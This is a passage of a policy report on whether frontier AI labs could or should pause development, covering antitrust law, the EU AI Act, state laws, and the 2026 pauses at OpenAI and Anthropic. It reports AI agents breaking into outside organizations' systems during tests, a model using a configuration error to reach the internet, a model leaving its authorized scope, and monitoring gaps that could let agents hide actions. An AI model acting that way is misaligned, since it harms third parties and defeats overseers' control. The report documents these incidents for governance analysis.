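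By November, Amodei also wanted regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That would be a real stop, but only for companies whose own models fell short, much as in the system Hubinger had defended in 2023.

Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states if inspectors could verify it. It would not address Amodei's other reasons for continuing, which are the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

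## Could companies lawfully agree to pause, or a government order it?

A company can lawfully stop training or selling its own model at any time, but it might break competition law (called antitrust law in the US) if it agrees with a competitor that both will stop. Competition law protects customers from agreements between companies to compete less, and an agreement not to build or sell a product is one of the clearest examples.

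The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court therefore looks first for an agreement. If Anthropic shelves a model without agreeing with anyone to do so, it faces little risk under this rule, even if its customers are worse off.

Several companies can lawfully stop one after another, as long as each decides for itself. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts have refused to find a conspiracy when competitors adjust to one another without discussing it. Hubinger's companies would be fairly safe from such a finding because each is blocked by its own policy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which wait because each expects the other to wait, would also be fairly safe, provided they never discuss it.

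A conditional pause is legally riskier. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A public offer to competitors can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its rival to end a price war. The FTC may well see an offer to pause for safety differently because its purpose is very different, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about it.

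### Automatic illegality or a weighing of effects?

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal "per se", or automatically, whatever the companies' reasons.

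Suppose three companies agree to delay releasing their new models for six months because the models can help people make biological weapons. If a court applies the rule of reason, the companies could present their test results and argue that the delay was worthwhile. If the court instead considers the agreement automatically illegal, customers only have to prove that the agreement exists and that it cost them money.

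The companies would have some arguments for the gentler test. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that limits on output are normally illegal per se, but it weighed the effects anyway because a sports league cannot exist without some agreed rules. Courts may also hesitate to rule an agreement illegal per se if they have little experience with that type of agreement, and a pause triggered by a failed safety test would be new to them.

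Even under the gentler test, safety might not count as a benefit. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

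Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would never have dealt with the companies. The distinction seems weak, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. Companies would probably do better to argue that a pause gives customers a product they can trust.

A company that loses an antitrust suit pays three times the damages, so customers who show that a pause cost them $1 billion can recover $3 billion. Customers and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities approve of the pause, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal cases. Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court will deter companies from agreeing to pause, even if they would eventually win.

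### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest?

Felstead's two analyses suggest roughly the following order, from least to most exposed.

| Design | Legal exposure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Very low | The companies have no agreement |
| Companies share test results and reports of accidents | Low if they share only technical information | Release dates or prices could help them avoid competing |
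| Companies write a common safety standard | Low to moderate | Courts weigh the effects of standards work, but a promise not to sell until a model meets the standard resembles a pause |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which can stop all of them | Considerable | One company's failed test limits another company's output |
| Companies promise each other to halt | Highest | This is a direct agreement to limit output |

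In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they shared the results. Tests of unreleased models would give more warning, but they could show a competitor what is coming and roughly when.

The shared auditor is easier to defend if it uses objective tests and has no discretion over who must stop. But a pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify each other, allow inspections and pay penalties for cheating. Those features also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and establish its terms.

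OpenAI's Charter contains a promise that could violate antitrust law. It says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But assisting the project would require the other developer's consent and probably a contract, which a court might see as an agreement between competitors that one of them will leave the market.

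A company can bind itself with little antitrust risk by giving an outside body the power to stop that company alone. The risk is low because no competitor is a party to the contract. This arrangement also removes one weakness of the usual RSP, in which the company judges itself. The antitrust risk returns if the same body can also stop company B because company A failed a test.

### Can companies get permission?

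The simplest remedy is for companies to ask the Justice Department first, through its business review procedure, how it would probably respond to a planned pause. Their request could describe the test, the length of the pause and the conditions for restarting. But the Department's answer would not stop customers or states from suing.

New general guidance would have the same limitation, and a later administration could change it. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for public comment on replacing them. Under the old guidelines, a joint research project was presumed safe if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable research. That rule would hardly help a pause that includes every leading developer.

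Congress could offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will weigh the effects of qualifying joint research. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $1 billion instead of $3 billion in the earlier example. The law probably covers joint safety tests, but not agreements that restrict what the participants sell. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to public review.

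Another model is the antitrust exemption that Congress created in 2015 for companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and assistance that help prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. It would protect A's warning to B about a failed test, but it is less clear whether it would protect B's promise to stop. The draft also lets the authorities ask a court to block conduct that harms competition.

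Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to such exemptions. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes him as saying that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His objection is strong if the companies choose the standard, run the tests and decide when a pause ends, but weaker if an exemption covers only short pauses that a public body has approved.

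A government order would be the cleanest solution to the legal problem, because companies are not conspiring when they obey a law that requires every developer to stop at a certain threshold. Felstead considered this the best solution but the least likely in the near term.

In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. OpenAI can do much useful work without either, such as delaying its own models, admitting outside evaluators and publishing its test results. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing too. But Altman's remark does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic could safely sign a contract to stop together. Two months later, lawyers still saw enough antitrust risk to publish advice on limiting it, in Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety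 Pacts* (2026).

### Whom can a government stop now?

The European Union can already take one developer's model off its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these demands requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

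This power works like a company-level pause. The Commission acts on evidence about one developer's model, and rivals can continue unless the Commission has a case against them too. It can act against an American or Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe, though a recall cannot retrieve weights that are already published.

The Commission has much less power over training. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers must consider risks that arise during development, which may give the Commission grounds to ask for some safeguards at that stage, but the Act does not clearly allow it to halt the training of an unreleased model. The Act also excludes most purely internal use, which is the use that matters most for automated research. A company could therefore withdraw a model from Europe and continue to use it for AI research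 in California.

California's Senate Bill 53 gives officials no power to stop training or release. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If a developer's framework promises a pause and the developer doesn't pause, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is a small deterrent if continuing is worth $2 billion. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

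New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach. The version legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this provision.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less legal force. It is voluntary, so nobody can use it to stop a company that backs out. Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it calls for companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators.

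The president's signature also would not protect companies that used the Accord to arrange a joint pause. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that informal approval from government officials gives no immunity from antitrust law. Companies need an exemption or an order based on a statute.

The roughly 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would be a precedent for a government stop only if an official ordered it under a power the government could use again. Before basing a claim about federal power on the suspension, we would need to know who caused it, on what legal ground, and whether comparable models stayed available.

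| Rule | Can it stop a release? | Can it halt training? | Whom would it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Not clearly | One developer at a time |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | No | Nobody directly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Nobody directly |
| White House Accord | No | No | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposal of November 2026 | Yes | Yes | One developer, though it could also slow the whole industry |

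Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe the resulting gap, in which companies build the models and decide how to use them, while outside evaluators can examine them and warn but cannot stop anything. They suggest that a company start by publishing, on its own, who has the authority to halt its work and whether anyone has ever used or tested that authority. A contract that gives an outsider the power to stop the company, and eventually a law, would come later. They looked at fifty older safeguards from other fields and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is encouraging for a company willing to go first, but they studied only safeguards that survived, so we cannot tell how many early efforts died out.

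### The proposals of November 2026

In June 2026, Amodei called for giving the American government the legal power to block dangerous deployments, which it lacked. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described such a power as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of an Anthropic proposal. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

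His essay of 30 November extended the proposed power to training and internal use. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, internal use or training. Amodei did not say which agency would decide, but he wanted a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

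An agency deciding whether to block training before it starts could not test the new model, so it would have to base its decision on tests of the previous model, forecasts of what the new one could do, and the company's security. It could make a better decision partway through training, when it could test the new model, but by then the company may already have a dangerous model to guard. A sensible law would therefore require approval before training and further tests at fixed points during it.

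Amodei argued that a law is necessary because one company that abandons its voluntary promises can endanger the public, even if all the others keep theirs. Lotz reports that he wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules, which would give them a reason to do more than the minimum.

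OpenAI published its proposal for capability limits a few hours later. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is who decides, with Amodei relying on the law and OpenAI on an agreement between companies. OpenAI gave governments no specific role and did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

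This makes OpenAI's version more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. Felstead (2025) counts a coordinated limit on capabilities as a possible restriction of output, so companies that agreed to stop at a certain level could be sued on the same grounds as companies that agreed to pause. A government could remove the problem by writing the same limits into law. OpenAI may not object, since Altman welcomed a federal safety framework in September.

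OpenAI's reason for wanting common rules is persuasive. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. OpenAI published its perplexity scores as a step towards a shared measure. A company can publish such scores alone with little legal risk, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code.

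### Would such a law protect the public or the leading companies?

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. They worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can pay for compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

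Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a strongly partisan commentary, goes further, claiming that Anthropic, its investors and people close to Amodei control the institutions that would do the auditing. Its evidence falls far short of showing such broad control. But evaluators who depend on a company's money or hope to work there may be reluctant to stop it. A law could reduce this danger by having the government choose and pay the evaluators and requiring them to disclose their financial interests.

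Whether a law favors the leader also depends on its design. A threshold rule stops the leader first, so it would have been a real setback for Anthropic in late 2026. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would suit Anthropic better, because it tends to preserve the companies' current ranking. Exempting companies whose models are far from the frontier would protect most newcomers from either rule.

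Other critics thought Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The ban would apply to every company in the country, regardless of its safeguards, and companies would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it. Lawmakers would still have to define superintelligence precisely enough for developers to know when to stop.

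An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue at home, and the Trump administration has long preferred light rules so that the United States can stay ahead of China. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures to slow Chinese developers. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centers, improve protection against theft, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. These measures might give American companies more time, although their lead on cyber tests had already shrunk to months.

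In September Amodei ranked possible agreements with China and other authoritarian states by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a broad slowdown or pause. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, considered the cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments could instead make companies pay for the risks they create, or limit the electricity and water that data centers use. A government could do either without another country's consent, but limits on electricity would slow careful developers as well as careless ones.

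American politics may be the more immediate obstacle. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats had called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful. She thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might now cooperate on AI safety.

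## What happened when companies paused in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026 without waiting for a law or for each other. Neither stopped all of its capability research, and most pauses lasted weeks.

The pauses affected different stages of model development. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks, often in practice environments where it can run code and use other software.

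| Company | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ended it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations, from 23 July | Other testing and most training | Several weeks for outside tests, less for in-house ones | New safeguards | Incidents |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Other RL | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Review and better monitoring | Incidents |
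| OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Some research under stricter controls | Two weeks | More secure environments and wider monitoring | Incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Incident and a possible threshold |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Work that met them | From 7 August, with different end dates | A move to more secure systems | Threshold |
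| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Work with weaker models | 6 to 11 days, until 1 October | A security overhaul and no internet access | Incident |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Development of later models | Open-ended | Unclear | Judgment after internal tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale research and sales | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic must be satisfied with security and alignment | Judgment |

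### The summer pauses

Both companies first stopped because their own agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had stopped. Right after the incident, OpenAI suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever their tools let them run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

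OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. In the meantime, it did smaller training runs and tests to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI did not say when the hold on the large run began, but if it began when OpenAI announced the attack, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

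OpenAI restricted work on Astra, which had no part in the attack, from 7 August because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber. Each Astra project could resume once OpenAI had moved it to a more secure system, starting with safety and alignment projects. This order is sensible because those projects can produce the safeguards that the other projects need. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after imposing the restrictions.

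Anthropic started searching the transcripts of its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding that Claude might have reached the internet. The search covered 141,000 test runs and showed that Claude models had broken into three organizations, the first in April. On 4 August the UK's AISI reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during an AISI test.

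After Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, news outlets disagreed about whether its pause on outside evaluations of unreleased models was over. Reuters reported that the evaluations had resumed after several weeks, with new safeguards. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that the post gave no date for lifting the pause. Both said Anthropic had halted its in-house tests only briefly.

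Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

After these pauses, both companies introduced rules for stopping much smaller pieces of work. Anthropic built a system that ends a task if the model seems to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which critics of RSPs have long wanted for decisions about whole models.

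### OpenAI stops again in September

The summer's improvements did not prevent another failure. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, a much broader stop than the one in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days if OpenAI stopped everything on the day of the incident, and at least six if it waited until the announcement.

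OpenAI used the pause, which lasted less than two weeks, to cut off internet access and have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about, and the company fixed them. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realizing it was dangerous, but they released an updated version only after OpenAI contacted them.

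The evidence that OpenAI had secured its own systems is weaker. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, described several weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

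On 28 September, during the same pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. AISI later tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI evidently kept developing the series.

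OpenAI called the original Astra its most aligned model to date just before releasing it. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. GPT-6.1's failure a few weeks later suggests that this improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version. A company that ends a pause because one model passes its tests therefore has to test the next one just as carefully.

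### Anthropic delays a model it has not yet trained

Anthropic's November delay was different because it came before the dangerous activity. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. Anthropic first wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

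Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to security, safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. It had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and replacing some outside software with its own.

Two smaller delays accompanied the pretraining delay. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic postponed the launch of some finished models until it could detect misuse better. It also delayed the full internal use of an advanced model for more testing and stronger monitoring. This second delay got much less attention than the pretraining delay, although it bears more directly on loss of control. We can't tell how much protection it gave without knowing how long it lasted or which uses Anthropic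 still allowed.

### Did company policies cause the pauses?

The restrictions on Astra are the clearest example of a company stopping because of its RSP. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The policy worked much as its designers had hoped, because OpenAI acted on an early warning instead of waiting for certainty.

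OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not stop the models that attacked Hugging Face. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so those models were rated High at most, and the framework did not restrict development at that level. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It wrote new security requirements while its largest run was on hold, so the conditions for restarting did not exist when the pause began.

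Anthropic's policy did not cause its summer pauses either, because the company had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February. Staff saw that something had gone wrong and stopped the work involved. That was good crisis management, but rivals and the public could not have predicted the pauses from the policy.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. If the model was as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it was presumably at the Critical level too. OpenAI's policy requires protection against unauthorized actions before such a model is released, so the policy may have left the company little choice. But the available accounts describe a decision based on internal tests and researchers' concerns, and they don't mention a threshold.

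Anthropic decided on its November delay before it declared, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold for automated research. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October.

Amodei also said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, Lotz reports. This is believable, since no known event explains the timing. The summer's incidents had still influenced his thinking. In September he said that the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in building new AI had convinced him the industry must slow down, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The delay seems to have been a discretionary judgment by people whom earlier failures had made more cautious.

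Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group working on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but objected to relying on such judgments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes him calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The main advantage of a threshold over pausing in response to an incident is that rivals know in advance when a company will stop and can prepare to do the same.

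### How did rivals react?

Rivals usually had no chance to respond to a pause while it was happening. OpenAI disclosed its two-week RL pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Anthropic disclosed its RL pause on 31 August, after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI announced its September pause while it was in force but took three weeks to disclose the restart.

The day after OpenAI's August announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. But if Anthropic had paused for several weeks and mostly resumed by 31 August, it had probably already stopped some training when it made this claim. The two companies had stopped similar work at about the same time, but the public saw OpenAI as the first to stop.

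News of an accident seems to have had more effect than news of a pause. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found break-ins that it had missed for up to three months. The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI's report led Anthropic to look for the same fault, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to start the search that week. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents in August and September. Google's incidents dated from May, and the company reported them only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

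OpenAI responded to Amodei's call for slower development on 12 September by matching his least demanding commitment, to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" without naming any policy he would adopt.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also thought Amodei's direction was correct. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes all four leading companies as endorsing a slower pace that day. It also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. OpenAI's pause later that month and Anthropic's delay in the autumn partly met his challenge, though OpenAI had an accident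 to deal with.

Mark Zuckerberg was less receptive, implying on 15 September that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He gave Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns as an example of what a company could do. His position is close to Hubinger's in 2023, but without a common rule that would make a less careful company do the same.

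Companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay and two days after the incident at OpenAI. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google initially restricted access to Argon. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary on Freedom Bunker, reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Google said Neon ranked first on an independent index of coding agents.

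These releases do not show that anyone sped up to take advantage of a pause. A model released in November has usually been in development for many months, so Google had probably scheduled Neon before OpenAI stopped in September. A better test would be whether Google moved staff or computing power into capability research after learning that Anthropic would delay. Google has shown little sign of following Anthropic's example.

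### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running the models it monitors, that would cost roughly $200 million a year. This cost, unlike the delay, continues after the pause, and a rival that does not monitor its models avoids it.

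Security work also takes up staff time. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April, months before it paused anything. According to Gizmodo, this work took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic never called the reassignment a pause, but it may have delayed some features for customers.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic should lose less than six weeks overall, because its small-scale research continues and Amodei expects that work to recover some of the time.

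He has made a similar claim about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. In October he wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That estimate comes from someone defending the decision, and it combines Anthropic's lead with customers and its lead in research. Anthropic gave up part of its lead with customers but could still use the model for its own research.

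The training delay does not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, but still raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November. Tech Trenches reports that its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei published his essay, but this is almost no evidence of what investors thought of the delay. They had already known about it for five weeks, and some funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes.

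OpenAI, by contrast, would not go public in 2026, Altman said in September, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying may have been a large sacrifice, but OpenAI could have had other reasons to wait, and going public later may raise as much money.

### Could pauses this short show whether a leader falls behind?

The main argument against stopping alone is that less careful rivals will overtake the company that stops. None of these pauses lasted long enough to test it. A rival three months behind would have closed only about a sixth of the gap during OpenAI's two-week RL pause, even if OpenAI had stopped all its work. After Anthropic's six-week pause, a rival that started three months behind would still be about seven weeks behind.

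The pauses are also too few to support a general rule, and they are not independent of one another. All of the summer's RL and evaluation pauses followed intrusions by agents during tests, and OpenAI's September pause followed another failure to keep a model off the internet. We can learn a good deal from these pauses about how companies react when a model embarrasses them in public, but less about what a company would do if its model crossed a threshold without public notice or a victim outside the company, and with billions of dollars at stake.

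Most of what is known about the pauses comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which pauses to announce, so outsiders may never hear of times when staff recommended a pause and management refused.

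OpenAI and Anthropic, two close rivals, each stopped valuable work, kept selling their existing models and remained near the front. Their cases count against the strongest claim about competition, that no frontier developer can stop voluntarily without losing its position. Both kept their positions partly because the pauses were narrow. OpenAI never had to withdraw Astra from paying customers, and Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the month it had planned to begin pretraining their successor.

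Anthropic's delay is the first to give rivals several weeks' notice, so it is the best test so far of whether any will follow. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI responded by proposing shared limits instead of a matching delay. If Anthropic extends its delay in January, the embedded evaluators could confirm that pretraining has not begun and report which safeguards are still missing. Rivals would then have to decide whether to wait too.

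## Should one company stop first and resume if no one follows?

Anthropic's six-week delay was not conditional on what rivals did. A company can also make a pause conditional, either by promising to stop if all the others stop or by stopping first for a limited time and resuming if they don't follow.

### A promise to stop if everyone else does

In March 2026 a campaign called Stop the AI Race organized a protest outside the offices of major AI companies, asking each to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. The blogger Scott Alexander, who announced the protest in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would probably do more to raise awareness. David Krueger, who spoke at that month's protests, saw such promises as a first step. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On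 Pausing AI* quotes the order he had in mind, in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the pause becomes international.

The protesters left out Google DeepMind because Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time, had informally agreed to the idea in principle. His words, which Shapira's *Special Report* reproduces, were cautious. At Davos in January, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He replied, "I think so," and added that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination, which was hard.

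Hassabis said what he would advocate but did not promise what his company would do. In July Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, asked whether Hassabis spoke for Google DeepMind, because one of its policy leads had mocked a post in favor of a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, and his January remark does not bind his successor.

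Anthropic had also expressed interest by March, but Alexander noted that its new policy made no explicit commitment. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, responded to the company's June statement about a conditional pause in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, arguing that the company wanted people to talk about an option it did not plan to take. Tech Trenches dismissed the statement as a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

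This criticism applies better to the protesters' wording than to Anthropic's. The protesters' wording requires every AI company in the world to agree, so one small start-up could release all the others from their promises by refusing. Anthropic's condition covers only developers near the frontier. Companies can keep promises of this kind without stopping as long as nobody sets a date, but the promises could become useful if somebody else set one. For example, a government could ask every company that had made such a promise to stop on 1 June, and a company that refused would have to break its word in public.

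### Should a careful company save its lead?

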